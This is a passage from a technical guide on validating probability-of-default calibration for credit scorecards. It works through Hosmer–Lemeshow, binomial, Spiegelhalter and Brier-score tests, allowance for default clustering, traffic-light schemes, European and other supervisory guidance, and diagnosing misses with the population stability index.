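H = sum over bands of (observed − expected)² / (N × PD × (1 − PD))

The five bands contribute 0.80, 4.07, 3.67, 1.29 and 0.06, so H = 9.90. If the PDs are right and the bands are large enough, H approximately follows a chi-square distribution. *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* (Tasche, 2006) explains that the degrees of freedom equal the number of bands when the data come from after the model was built. The 5% threshold for 5 degrees of freedom is 11.07, and the p-value is about 0.08, so the portfolio passes.

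That pass depends on the degrees of freedom used. Statistical software often uses two fewer, which is correct for testing a logistic regression on the sample used to fit it. With 3 degrees of freedom instead of 5, the p-value for the same H falls to 0.02, so a validator who accepts the software's default would report a failure.

The result also depends on how the accounts are banded. Merging the first three bands into one and the last two into another gives 117 bads against 90 expected in the first, and 68 against 60 in the second. H is then 9.35 on 2 degrees of freedom, with a p-value of 0.009. The speaker at the OCC's 2006 workshop said that this sensitivity to grouping had led to alternatives with standard groups. One uses ten groups with equal numbers of accounts, and another uses ten with equal numbers of expected bads. Both make it harder to choose bands that give a favorable result.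 The second is usually better for a prime portfolio, where a tenth of the accounts may contain hardly any expected bads.

Failing the test doesn't show whether the PDs are too high or too low. In the workshop's example, a bank with seven rating grades failed by a wide margin, with a statistic of 689 on 7 degrees of freedom. Most of the statistic came from one grade, where the bank expected 1,168 defaults and had 396. Over the whole portfolio it expected about 1,920 and had 919, so its PDs were on average about double the observed default rate. A supervisor worried about too little capital would not have objected to the total, but the bank underestimated defaults in the riskiest grade, where it expected 149 and had 177.

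The same example shows how sensitive the formula is when few defaults are expected. The best grade had three defaults against an expected 1.1, which the slide rounded to 1. The rounding raised that grade's contribution from 3.3 to 4.0. This increase was too small to matter in a total of 689, but it could have changed the result of a closer test.

A bank also cannot use the p-value to track calibration quality over time. *The art of probability-of-default curve calibration* (2012) uses chi-square p-values to rank four calibration methods on the same sample, but warns against comparing p-values from different samples, partly because they tend to be higher in years with few defaults. If every band in the five-band portfolio had half as many accounts and half as many bads, the PDs would be just as wrong, but H would halve and the p-value would rise from 0.08 to 0.42.

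### Why the tests disagree

On the same 185 bad accounts, the portfolio clearly fails, two bands fail before correction but pass after it, and the model passes Hosmer–Lemeshow. These results do not contradict each other, because the tests check different things. The portfolio test checks whether the overall level is right, and Hosmer–Lemeshow checks whether any of the five PDs is wrong in either direction.

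All five bands had more bads than expected. If each band were equally likely to fall above or below its expected count, the chance of all five falling above would be 1 in 32. The portfolio test adds the differences with their signs, so 4, 11, 12, 7 and 1 sum to 35. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test squares the differences before adding them, which removes the signs.

H splits exactly into two parts. The square of the portfolio z, 8.46, measures the miss in the overall level. The remaining 1.44 measures how far the pattern across bands departs from what that overall miss would produce. The first part is far above 3.84, the 5% threshold for 1 degree of freedom. The second has 4 degrees of freedom and is smaller than chance alone would usually produce. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test compares the sum of the two with the higher threshold for 5 degrees of freedom, so it is less likely to detect a miss that is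 mostly in the overall level.

The reverse can happen too. Suppose the second and fourth bands had missed by the same amounts in the other direction, with 19 bads instead of 41 and 33 instead of 47. H would still be 9.90, but the portfolio would have 149 bads against 150 expected, and z would be −0.08.

The portfolio test is the better guide for the actual data. The PDs are too low in every band, and a bank that uses them to set reserves or prices will lose money on the portfolio as a whole. The Hosmer–Lemeshow pass does not contradict this, because a test spread over five bands was not powerful enough to confirm the problem.

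### Calibration intercept and slope

Neither test describes the error in a form that suggests a repair. For that, a validator can fit a logistic regression of the outcomes on the bank's own predictions:

ln(odds of going bad) = a + b × ln(predicted odds of going bad)

If the PDs are right, the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too spread out, with PDs too low for safe borrowers relative to risky ones. Line B on the OCC's old chart, where the odds had halved at every score, would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of ln 2, or 0.69. Line C, where doubling the odds took 40 points rather than 20, would have a slope of 0.5.

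The validator should first estimate the intercept with the slope fixed at 1. For the five bands, this gives a = 0.22 with a standard error of 0.075. Since e to the power 0.22 is about 1.24, the odds of going bad were 24% higher than predicted, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 44%. The estimate divided by its standard error is 2.9, almost the same as the portfolio z, because both measure the overall level.

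Fitting the intercept a and slope b together gives a slope of 0.95 with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 1.10, so there is no sign that the PDs are too spread out or too compressed. The intercept is now 0.01, which looks like perfect calibration, but it applies to an account with predicted odds of 1, or a PD of 50%, and no account in the portfolio has a PD near that. A report that gives only this intercept would hide a 23% excess of bad accounts. Testing a = 0 and b = 1 together gives a p-value of about 0.015, which is evidence of miscalibration.

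The method also assumes that the error follows a straight line in log odds. In the table, observed bads exceed expected bads by 20%, 37%, 30%, 18% and 5% in bands one to five. These differences may be noise, but if the middle bands really were worse than both ends, a straight line could not describe the error.

### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram can reveal curvature that the calibration slope misses. The validator plots the observed bad rate against the average PD for each band. Bands on the diagonal are well calibrated, and bands above it have PDs that are too low. All five points in the example lie above the diagonal, so it is easy to see that the model underestimates risk in every band. On linear axes, the first three bands, which hold nine-tenths of the accounts, would crowd into one corner, so logarithmic axes work better for credit portfolios.

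A plot needs to show how much the bad rates could vary by chance. One option is to draw the range in which each bad rate should fall if the PD is right. For the second band, the two-sided 95% range is 0.64% to 1.36%, and the observed 1.37% is just outside. For the fifth, the range is 5.8% to 14.2%, so a bad rate near the middle is little help in telling whether the PD is really 8% or 12%.

The analyst still has to choose the bands, as in the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. A newer version, the CORP diagram, sets them automatically. It sorts accounts by PD and merges neighbors wherever the observed default rate would otherwise fall as the PD rises. In the example, the five observed rates already rise from band to band, so the method would leave the bands unchanged.

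*Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025) compares CORP diagrams with formal tests on four predictive models. The curves for two models generally stayed within the bands that allow for chance, while the curves for the other two crossed them. A formal calibration test agreed with the diagrams. For all four models, the largest significant deviations were among the highest predictions. In credit, those would be the riskiest accounts, of which a lender usually has the fewest.

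A model can look well calibrated on a diagram and still fail a formal test. In *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (2026), the points for one neural network and one model built from decision trees lay closest to the diagonal, but a test of "strong calibration" rejected both, along with every other fitted model. Only the true mean passed, which a bank never knows. These rejections may not be serious, because every fitted model is somewhat wrong and a sensitive enough test will reject them all. The validator still has to decide whether the error matters.

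### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the outcome and the PD:

Brier score = average of (outcome − PD)²

The example portfolio has a Brier score of 0.01782, where lower is better. *Calibration of Machine Learning Classifiers for Probability of Default Modelling* (2017) uses only this measure, out of several common ones, because it needs no score bands.

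That score means little by itself, because a low default rate produces a low score whatever the model does. A forecast of 1.85% for every account, which doesn't separate good borrowers from bad, would score 0.01816, and the bank's PDs improve on that by only about 2%. The Basel Committee's researchers therefore recommended comparing a model's score with that of such a trivial forecast.

They went further and argued that the Brier score mostly reflects discrimination and isn't a measure of calibration accuracy at all. The trivial forecast supports this argument because it matches the overall bad rate exactly, unlike the bank's PDs, and still has the worse score.

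Splitting the score into three parts separates the two qualities:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the PD and the bad rate in each band, weighted by accounts, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each band's bad rate and the overall bad rate, so it is higher when the bands separate borrowers better by risk. Uncertainty depends only on the overall bad rate.

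| Part | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.000018 |
| Resolution | 0.000360 |
| Uncertainty | 0.018158 |
| Brier score | 0.017816 |

Miscalibration accounts for about a thousandth of the Brier score. Correcting every PD perfectly would lower the score from 0.01782 to 0.01780, so a bank that monitors only the Brier score would miss that it had 23% more bad accounts than it forecast.

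Even the reliability part is hard to interpret. If the PDs were perfect, chance variation in bad rates would still give it an expected value of 0.000017 in this portfolio, close to the observed 0.000018. More than half of that expected value comes from the fifth band, which has only 200 accounts and a very noisy bad rate. That band's bad rate happened to be close to its forecast, which offset the larger misses in other bands.

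### Spiegelhalter's test

The Basel Committee's researchers saw limited use for the Brier score in validation, partly because they lacked a statistical test for it. Tasche's 2006 chapter describes one, named after the statistician David Spiegelhalter. If every PD is right, the expected score is the average of PD × (1 − PD). The test compares the actual score with that:

Z = (Brier score − expected score) / standard deviation of the score

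The variance of the score is the sum of PD × (1 − PD) × (1 − 2PD)² over all accounts, divided by the square of the number of accounts. In the example, the expected score is 0.01448 and the standard deviation is 0.00112. Z is therefore 2.97 and the two-sided p-value is about 0.003, so the PDs fail the test.

Some algebra shows why this is so close to the portfolio test. The difference between the actual and expected scores equals the average of

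(outcome − PD) × (1 − 2PD)

The first factor is the ordinary miss, with its sign. The second is a weight, which is 0.99 for a PD of 0.5% and 0.80 for a PD of 10%. In a portfolio of low PDs, the test therefore adds up the misses with nearly equal weights, and it has the same weakness, since misses in opposite directions cancel. A miss on an account with a PD of 50% has no effect on Z because its weight is zero.

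Unlike the binomial and Hosmer–Lemeshow tests, this test has the advantage of using each borrower's own PD. Tasche noted that those two tests replace individual PDs with the grade average, which can bias the variance. This makes no difference in the five-band example, because all accounts in a band have the same PD. It matters more for a machine-learning model that gives every borrower a different PD.

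### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error, a popular measure in machine learning, is the average absolute gap between the PD and the bad rate in each band, weighted by accounts:

ECE = sum over bands of (accounts in band / all accounts) × |bad rate − PD|

In the example this equals 35 / 10,000, or 0.35 percentage points. Absolute values can't cancel, so the measure would be the same if some of the bands' errors had the opposite sign.

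The ECE looks small, as it nearly always will in a credit portfolio. Even a model that gave every borrower a PD of zero would have an ECE of only 1.85 points here. The validator should compare the ECE with the average forecast PD of 1.5%, of which it is about 23%. The ECE also treats a gap of 0.5 points as equally serious in every band, although that gap would double the bad rate in the first band and raise it by only a twentieth in the fifth.

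Like the reliability part of the Brier score, ECE is above zero even for perfect PDs. In this portfolio, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.21 points on average. Smaller bands would raise that figure, while merging bands again lets errors in opposite directions cancel. ECE has no p-value of its own, but a validator can estimate one by simulating outcomes from the bank's PDs many times and counting how often the simulated ECE exceeds 0.35.

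### Choosing tests before seeing the results

The example with two reversed bands makes a useful check on any set of tests. Every miss has the same size as before, and only two of the directions change:

| Measure | All five bands miss upward (185 bads) | Two bands miss downward (149 bads) |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio z | 2.91 | −0.08 |
| Spiegelhalter's Z | 2.97 | −0.07 |
| Intercept, slope fixed at 1 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
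| Hosmer–Lemeshow H | 9.90 | 9.90 |
| Reliability part of the Brier score | 0.000018 | 0.000018 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.35 points | 0.35 points |

The first three measures respond to the overall level, and the last three to the size of the misses, regardless of direction. Running all three from the same group adds little, and using one from each group with a reliability diagram covers most of what a back-test can detect.

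The validation plan should specify the main test before the outcomes arrive. With the five-band data, a bank could truthfully report that the portfolio passed the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, that no band failed after correction, that the intercept from the joint fit was 0.01 and that the Brier score was better than that of a trivial forecast, yet still have 35 more bad accounts than it had planned for. If the bank uses the PDs for reserves or a loss forecast, the portfolio test is the natural main test, because those uses depend on the total. If it uses them to set prices for each band, the validator also needs the band tests.

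Better statistics will not remove the need for judgment. In 2005 the Basel Committee's researchers concluded that "no really powerful tests of adequate calibration are currently available", and recommended combining several techniques with qualitative checks. Casellina and colleagues, writing 21 years later with far more data, still found no back-testing method free of limitations. That verdict is probably too gloomy about detecting errors at a retail lender with thousands of bad accounts a year, which can measure a 10% miss quite precisely. But the lender can't use any of these formulas to determine how large a miss it should accept.

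## Setting the pass mark when defaults cluster

The pass mark is how far a bank lets the default rate exceed the forecast before its PDs fail. Tests that assume independent defaults put the mark too close to the forecast, because a bad year hurts many borrowers at once. Allowing for bad years moves the mark so much further away that PDs with serious errors can pass. The bank therefore also has to decide how large an error it will accept, which no statistical test can determine.

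### Why defaults rise and fall together

When unemployment rises, thousands of borrowers lose income in the same few months. Higher interest rates and falling house prices also affect many borrowers at once, as can the bank's own decisions, such as loosening income checks for a whole vintage. The effects of a recession don't average out across a large portfolio the way individual misfortunes like illness or divorce do.

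Casellina and colleagues simulated how default clustering affects the binomial test. They generated a million default counts for each of many portfolios whose PDs were exactly right, and applied the test at the 5% level. With independent defaults, the PDs failed about 5% of the time, as expected. With moderate clustering and a PD of 5%, they failed 21.9% of the time in portfolios of 500 borrowers and 36.8% of the time in portfolios of 10,000. False alarms were more frequent in larger portfolios because the test's limit was closer to the forecast default rate, while the swings in the default rate shared by all borrowers were just as large.

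### The one-factor formula

The standard way to model clustering is the one-factor model, named after Oldrich Vasicek, which also underlies the Basel capital formulas. Each borrower's creditworthiness depends partly on their own luck and partly on a factor x that all borrowers share, usually interpreted as the state of the economy. A borrower defaults if their creditworthiness falls below a threshold, which the modeler sets so that the average default rate over all values of x equals the PD. The asset correlation ρ is the share of the variation in creditworthiness that comes from x.

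In a very large pool, individual luck averages out and the default rate depends only on x:

default rate = Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) − √ρ × x) / √(1 − ρ))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The factor x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and negative values represent bad years. x is below −1.645 in 5% of years, so putting that value into the formula gives the 95% limit.

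Take the five-band portfolio from the previous section as one pool with a PD of 1.5%, and suppose that ρ is 0.04. Φ⁻¹(0.015) is −2.170 and √0.04 is 0.2, so the limit is

Φ((−2.170 + 0.2 × 1.645) / √0.96) = Φ(−1.879) = 3.0%

With independent defaults the limit was 1.70%, so the observed 1.85% failed. Now it passes easily.

| State of the economy (x) | Share of years this bad or worse | Default rate | Bads per 10,000 |
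|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 0.78% | 78 |
| 0 | 50% | 1.34% | 134 |
| −0.63 | 26% | 1.85% | 185 |
| −1 | 16% | 2.22% | 222 |
| −1.645 | 5% | 3.01% | 301 |

If the PD is right, the bank should expect a rate of 1.85% or worse in about one year in four. The rate in a middling year is only 1.34%, because a few very bad years pull up the average. A correct long-run PD will therefore look slightly too high in most years. (Treating the pool as infinitely large makes little difference with 10,000 accounts. Giving each band its own PD lowers the 95% limit to about 2.9%.)

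The model also explains why all five bands missed in the same direction. With x at −0.63, it predicts 25, 37, 49, 48 and 24 bads in the five bands, and the bank observed 24, 41, 52, 47 and 21. Either one mildly bad year or PDs that are about a fifth too low every year would account for the whole pattern, and a single year of outcomes isn't enough to tell which is the cause.

An asset correlation of 0.04 produces a correlation of only about 0.004 between the defaults of any two borrowers. But the portfolio's 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs, so the standard deviation of the yearly number of defaults is about 80, rather than the 12 it would be if defaults were independent. One year of data on these accounts therefore provides about as much information about the long-run default rate as a year of data on 230 independent accounts.

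### Which correlation to use

The limit depends heavily on ρ, which the bank can't observe directly. The Basel formulas use 0.04 for credit cards and similar revolving credit and 0.15 for home mortgages. Tasche (2003), in *A traffic lights approach to PD validation*, considered 0.05 appropriate for Germany and advised against anything above 0.24, the highest value in the Basel rules at the time.

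| Asset correlation | 95% limit on a 1.5% forecast | Chance of 1.85% or worse if the PD is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 2.2% | 17% |
| 0.04 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 0.10 | 4.1% | 27% |
| 0.15 | 4.8% | 26% |

This portfolio's default rate of 1.85% passes at every correlation above zero in the table, and a correlation of about 0.002 would be enough. The choice of correlation matters more for a default rate of 2.5% or 3.5%, which passes in some rows and fails in others.

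A high correlation ρ is cautious for setting capital, because the bank must hold more, but lenient for a back-test, because it widens the limit and lets worse PDs pass. A validator who takes ρ from a capital formula should say so and also show the result for a lower value.

Bad years also tend to follow bad years (serial correlation). Casellina and colleagues corrected the binomial test for both asset and serial correlation. For 200 borrowers with a PD of 5%, the 95% limit is a default rate of 7.5% if defaults are independent, 10% with an asset correlation of 0.05, and 13.5% if the serial correlation is also 0.8. Much of the last increase comes from how they specified the model. In most versions, serial correlation leaves the spread of any single year's default rate unchanged, but in theirs it makes the common factor more variable. By their formulas, the combination of 0.05 and 0.8 gives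 the same one-year limits as an asset correlation of about 0.13 alone. They say they chose this version to show how wide the limits can get, and a bank should be aware of that choice before copying the model.

### Do wide limits excuse everything?

A validator could fairly object that almost any model will pass such a test. If the true long-run default rate for the five-band portfolio were 1.8%, a fifth above the forecast, the PDs would fail a test with a 3.0% limit in only about one year in ten. If the true rate were 3%, twice the forecast, they would still pass in more than half of all years.

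The European data support this. Under the ordinary binomial test, grades containing 16.7% of the loans that Casellina and colleagues studied had PDs that were too low. With serial correlation of 0.8 and asset correlations of 0.05 to 0.10, that share fell to between 2.9% and 3.5%. With the lower asset correlation, no grade failed in 2024. The grades that failed in 2023 had an average PD of 1.6% and an average default rate of 7.8%, a gap so wide that a bank would hardly need a statistical test to notice it.

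More years of data help only slowly if the bank assumes a correlation. With ρ at 0.04 and independent years, the five-band portfolio's default rate would need to average 1.85% for more than 15 years before the PD failed. But the bank can instead use several years of data to estimate how much the default rate varies. Suppose the rates in five years are 1.7%, 1.9%, 1.8%, 2.0% and 1.85%. Their average is 0.35 points above the forecast, and their standard deviation is 0.11 points, so the standard error of the average is 0.05 points. The gap is seven standard errors, so the PD clearly fails. This is the idea behind the "normal test", which *Validation of credit default probabilities via multiple testing procedures* lists among the multi-year methods that can allow for dependence.

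Five calm years may understate how much default rates vary over a full cycle, so the figure of seven standard errors may be too high. That hardly matters in this example, because if 1.85% is the rate in good years, a PD of 1.5% is even further below the long-run average.

Casellina and colleagues also tried a multi-year test based on the second-highest default rate in the record, so that one exceptional year can't determine the result. With a PD of 1%, an asset correlation of 0.05 and eight years of data, the PD fails if the second-highest rate is above 2.27%. The multi-year test flagged 16.1% of the European banks' exposures, more than the 12.1% that failed the ordinary binomial test in 2024, even though the multi-year test allows for clustering within each year. It assumes that years are independent, and in their simulations a serial correlation of 0.4 raised its false alarm rate from 5%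 to 11%.

Overlapping 12-month windows count some defaults more than once, so testing calibration on them requires a method designed for overlapping windows, such as the one in *A hypothesis test for the long-term calibration in rating systems* (2023).

Another remedy is to compare the default rate with what the model would have forecast had it known how the economy would turn out. If unemployment and similar indicators explain three-quarters of the common factor, the remaining correlation is about 0.01, and the limit on a 1.5% forecast falls from 3.0% to 2.2%. The bank has to specify the link between unemployment and defaults before the outcomes are known, because afterwards someone can always find an indicator that explains the miss.

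### Point-in-time and through-the-cycle PDs

How much a year of high defaults counts against the PD depends on what the PD was meant to forecast. A point-in-time PD forecasts default risk for the coming period given current and expected conditions, so it should rise before or during a recession. A through-the-cycle PD averages over good and bad years, so it should stay roughly the same.

Suppose 0.8% of a pool defaults in a boom year and 2.8% in a recession, with a long-run average of 1.5%. A good point-in-time model might forecast 0.9% and 2.6%, while a good through-the-cycle model gives 1.5% in both years. The through-the-cycle PD looks barely half as high as it should be when compared with the recession's default rate, and the point-in-time PD of 2.6% looks far too high when compared with the long-run average. Both models are fine, but the point-in-time PD should be compared with the same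 year's default rate and the through-the-cycle PD with the long-run average.

Each kind therefore needs its own benchmark:

- **Point-in-time:** the default rate in the period the forecast covers, year after year.
- **Through-the-cycle:** the average of yearly default rates over a period with a fair mix of good and bad years.

The distinction also determines which of the two limits for the five-band portfolio is relevant. In the one-factor model, defaults are independent once the state of the economy is given, so the failed independence test is good evidence that 1.5% was the wrong PD for that year's conditions. The underlying rate that year was probably between 1.6% and 2.1%. The wider limit of 3.0% tests whether 1.5% is the right average over many years, and the same 185 bads are no evidence against that. A bank that priced one-year loans using a 1.5% PD underestimated the risk it was pricing,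 though perhaps no model could have foreseen the downturn.

Scorecards usually fall between point-in-time and through-the-cycle. In a recession, borrowers miss payments and run up card balances, so their scores drop and their PDs rise. The table that converts scores to PDs does not change, because the bank fitted it to one past period. A validator can use data from a downturn to see how far a model reacts to conditions. The model is close to point-in-time if borrowers shift into worse score bands and the default rate within each band stays steady. It is close to through-the-cycle if borrowers stay in their bands and the default rate in every band rises.

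The long-run benchmark is hard to build when a bank's data include no serious recession, as is the case for data from 2012 to 2019. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, sets out a procedure for the PDs used to calculate capital in the June 2026 version of its guide to internal models (ECB, 2026). The record must include at least the five most recent years. If defaults follow an economic indicator such as unemployment, the record must contain at least as large a share of bad years as the indicator shows over the past 20 years. The bank then compares its long-run rate with a reference rate. The ECB considers it best practice to base the reference rate on default rates from January 2008 to the end of 2019. A bank may use a figure below the reference rate if it can justify the difference.

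### When the sample is too large

Very large portfolios have the opposite problem. A card issuer with a million accounts and a PD of 1.5% expects 15,000 bads. Under the test that assumes independence, the 95% limit is 1.52%. If 15,300 accounts go bad, the PD fails with a p-value below 0.01. Yet with balances of $5,000 and a 60% loss rate, the 300 extra bads add $0.9 million to the $45 million the issuer expected to lose, and a 2% error does not justify rebuilding a scorecard.

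Widening the limit to allow for clustering removes this false alarm, but it also lets a PD pass when defaults are one and a half times the forecast. The alternative is to base the pass mark on the size of the error, measured in relative terms or in money.

A bank can derive such a mark from how it uses the PD. Suppose a lender's interest rates include a cushion of 0.3% of balances for losses above forecast. If each bad account loses 60% of its balance, an extra 0.5 percentage points of defaults would use up the cushion. With a forecast of 1.5%, the pass mark is therefore 2.0%, and the five-band portfolio, at 1.85%, would pass. A bank with a smaller cushion would need a lower mark, and one that uses the same PDs only to choose a cutoff score could accept a higher one.

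Sampling error still matters, so the validator should compare the pass mark with the range of plausible errors, not just the point estimate. For the five-band portfolio, the underlying default rate that year was probably between 1.06 and 1.41 times the forecast. The pass mark of 1.33 falls within this range, so the data do not show whether the PDs pass, and the validator needs another year of outcomes or an early look at newer vintages. The PDs would pass if the whole range were below 1.33, however small the p-value, and fail if it were all above.

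For PDs that feed into capital, the natural way to measure a calibration error is by its effect on capital. Casellina and colleagues took each grade that failed the binomial test, raised its PD to the lowest value that would have passed, and recalculated the bank's Tier 1 ratio, which is its core capital as a share of risk-weighted assets. Across all 45 banks, the ratio fell by 10.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) from 15.7%. The share of loans in failing grades was a poor guide to the effect at any one bank. At one bank, 13.9% of the loans studied were in failing grades and the ratio fell by 0.2 basis points, while at another the share was 29.5% and the ratio fell by 86.3 basis points. The method is lenient because it raises each failing PD only enough to pass the test, not to the observed default rate.

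### Traffic lights

A single pass mark forces a yes or no on results that are often in between, so traffic-light schemes add a middle zone. In Tasche's version, the bank picks two confidence levels, for example 95% and 99.9%, and works out the number of defaults for each. Below the first limit the light is green, between the two it is yellow, and above the second it is red. A yellow light means that the default rate does not fit the forecast well but could still be chance, so it would be unfair to hold the portfolio manager responsible for the gap. Tasche thought a red light left no reasonable doubt that the forecast was wrong.

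Tasche's own example shows what clustering does to the colors. With 1,000 loans and a PD of 1%, the bank expects 10 defaults:

| Asset correlation | 95% limit | 99.9% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 defaults | 21 defaults |
| 0.05 | 24 | 50 |
| 0.20 | 39 | 148 |

At a correlation of 0.20, the light turns red only after 148 defaults, about 15 times as many as the bank expected. That limit isn't reliable, since a second approximation that Tasche tried gives 118. For the five-band portfolio, 185 defaults would be a yellow light if defaults were independent, just short of the red limit of about 190. With a correlation of 0.04, the same 185 defaults would be a green light, and red would start at a default rate of 5.7%.

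*Machine Learning approach for Credit Scoring* (2020) uses a four-color scheme that splits the middle zone into yellow and orange. The scheme assumes independent defaults, so its colors change at fewer defaults than they would if it allowed for clustering. More colors make a report easier to read but add no information about the PDs.

A color is useful only if the bank has decided what follows from it. After a yellow result, the validator might have to look for a cause and repeat the test in six months, and a second yellow in a row might count as red. If years were independent, PDs that are exactly right would produce two yellows in a row by chance only about once in 400 pairs of years. Recessions often last more than one year, so in practice this will happen more often. A bank can also base the colors on money instead of probability, with green for errors that its pricing cushion covers,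 yellow for errors of up to twice the cushion and red for larger errors. This is probably the better scheme for a large retail portfolio, because even small errors are statistically significant in a portfolio that size.

### What supervisors outside the United States specify

Under the 2026 guidance, US banks choose both the test and the limit. European supervisors specify more, but mainly for the models that banks use to calculate capital. These documents don't cover scorecards that a bank uses only to approve or price loans.

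The ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) is the most specific text. It names one calibration test for PDs, the Jeffreys test from the previous section, which banks run on each rating grade and on the whole portfolio over a one-year period. Its other measures are the area under the curve, which assesses rank-ordering, and migration statistics and the Herfindahl index (a measure of concentration), which assess stability. Large euro-area banks still have to report validation results for all their approved internal models, according to the ECB's *Instructions for supervised entities on how to complete the form* (2024).

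The ECB set no p-value at which a PD fails the Jeffreys test, but it did set a scale for the validator's overall verdict. The scale is based on risk-weighted exposure, which is used to calculate capital requirements. A bias that could change risk-weighted exposure by 5% to 10% is a major deficiency, and one that could change it by 10% or more is severe. This is a materiality threshold of the kind described above, and it applies to errors in both directions.

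The reporting exercise has two weaknesses as a calibration test. First, it compares a PD meant as a long-run average with a single year's default rate, using a test that assumes defaults are independent, so many grades will fail in a recession even if their PDs are right. Second, it uses the final PD, which includes any margin the bank added for caution, so a generous margin can hide a poor estimate. The ECB acknowledged the limits of statistical tests and said it would take them into account. The exercise was mainly meant to compare models across banks, so a crude test that every bank runs the same way is more useful than a refined one that each bank adapts.

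The ECB's guide to internal models, now in version 4.1 of June 26, 2026, deals with both weaknesses. Banks compare the average PD, before any margin for caution, with each year's default rate and with the long-run average. They must set their own quantitative thresholds for back-testing, and a breach should lead to an investigation. The guide doesn't prescribe the Jeffreys test or any other single statistic for these comparisons.

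Two of the ECB's positions would also be useful to a US validator. A bank can't conclude that a PD is unbiased just because its difference from the long-run default rate is statistically insignificant. And if the PDs of several neighboring grades are all too low compared with their long-run default rates, the ECB treats the error as systematic, even if none of the differences is significant. The PDs in the five-band portfolio would fail on this ground alone if the observed default rates were long-run averages. It would be unfair to apply the rule to one-year rates, because a single bad year pushes the default rate up in every band.

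The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts common standards for banks across the European Union, released its *Supervisory handbook on the validation of rating systems* (2022) as a consultation draft and published the final version in August 2023. The handbook aimed to clarify the role of the validation function in a bank's governance, according to a summary by Hungary's central bank, the MNB (2023). The requirement to test calibration comes from the EBA's separate guidelines on estimating PDs, which call for quantitative tests supplemented by qualitative analysis. These requirements may change. The EBA's *Simplification and assessment of the credit risk framework* (2026), a discussion paper from February, covers harmonizing the tests for models that sort borrowers into grades and models that give each borrower an individual PD.

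The British and Canadian documents are closer to the American approach, because they cover models of every kind. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority published SS1/23, its model risk management principles for banks, in May 2023, and they took effect a year later. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) released a new version of its *Guideline E-23* in September 2025. It will replace the 2017 version on May 1, 2027 (Austin and Ariganello, 2026, *Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions New E-23 Model Risk Management*). The guideline applies to insurers and trust companies as well as banks.

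| Document | Status in December 2026 | Calibration test for PDs | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 2026 guidance | In force, non-binding | None named | The bank |
| ECB reporting instructions | Dated February 2019; reporting continues | Jeffreys test, by grade and portfolio | No p-value limit; severity scale at 5% and 10% of risk-weighted exposure |
| ECB guide, version 4.1 | Current since June 2026 | Comparison with yearly and long-run default rates | The bank |
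| UK SS1/23 | In effect since May 2024 | General principles, no PD test | The bank |
| OSFI Guideline E-23 | Takes effect May 1, 2027 | General principles, no PD test | The institution |

The American and European approaches are therefore closer than they first appear. The ECB tells banks which statistic to report and which comparisons to make, but no supervisor in Europe or the US has set a limit on how far a default rate may exceed its PD. A US bank that wants an outside reference for its pass mark can use the ECB's 5% and 10% scale if it first converts the scale into a measure relevant to how it uses the PDs, such as a share of expected losses or of its interest margin.

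## Finding the cause of a miss and recalibrating

If the five-band portfolio, with 185 bad accounts against an expected 150, fails the bank's chosen test, the bank needs to find the cause before it recalibrates. A coding error, a looser lending policy and a recession can each produce 35 extra bad accounts, and each needs a different remedy. Recalibration is quick, but it can be the wrong remedy. For example, if the software has been reading one branch's annual incomes as monthly ones, raising every PD will overcharge customers at all the other branches and leave the error in place.

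### Six checks, starting with the cheapest

| Possible cause | What to check | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| Data or coding error | Rescore a sample of accounts by hand from the original application data | The miss starts abruptly, often on the date of a software change |
| Changed applicant mix | Redo the forecast with the actual number of accounts in each score band | Each band performs as forecast, but the total does not |
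| Changed lending policy | Compare vintages from before and after the change at the same age | Only the newer vintages, or one sales channel, perform badly |
| Overrides | Test them separately from the other accounts | Most of the miss disappears without them |
| Changed economy | Look at other products and other lenders | Old and new vintages worsen in the same calendar months |
| Weaker ranking | Calibration slope and Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic | Bad rates have moved closer together across the bands |

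The validator should look for data errors first, in both the back-test and the model, because they make every later check unreliable. The first thing to check is the definition of a bad account. Other common sources of error are missing values that the software treats as zeros, a new version of a bureau score, and an outdated table for converting scores to PDs.

A miss can have several causes at once. The OCC acknowledged in its 1997 bulletin, now rescinded, that it may be hard to tell whether a shift comes from the lender's strategy or from the model.

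### Has the applicant mix changed?

The usual measure of a change in mix is the population stability index (PSI). It compares the share of accounts in each score band today with the share in the development sample:

PSI = sum over bands of (current share − development share) × ln(current share / development share)

Every term is zero or positive, so shifts in opposite directions cannot cancel. Here is an example with the same five bands and a riskier set of new customers:

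| Band | PD | Development share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 40% | 30% | 0.029 |
| 2 | 1% | 30% | 30% | 0.000 |
| 3 | 2% | 20% | 22% | 0.002 |
| 4 | 5% | 8% | 13% | 0.024 |
| 5 | 10% | 2% | 5% | 0.027 |
| All | | 100% | 100% | 0.082 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means the population is stable, and one above 0.25 means it has changed substantially. This population counts as stable, but its forecast bad rate has risen from 1.5% to 2.04%, or 54 more bad accounts per 10,000, with no change in any PD.

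The index can also overstate a change in risk. If half of band 1 moves to band 2, so that the shares are 20%, 50%, 20%, 8% and 2%, the PSI is 0.24, but the forecast bad rate rises only to 1.6%. The formula does not account for how risky each band is, so the validator should always report the new forecast next to the index.

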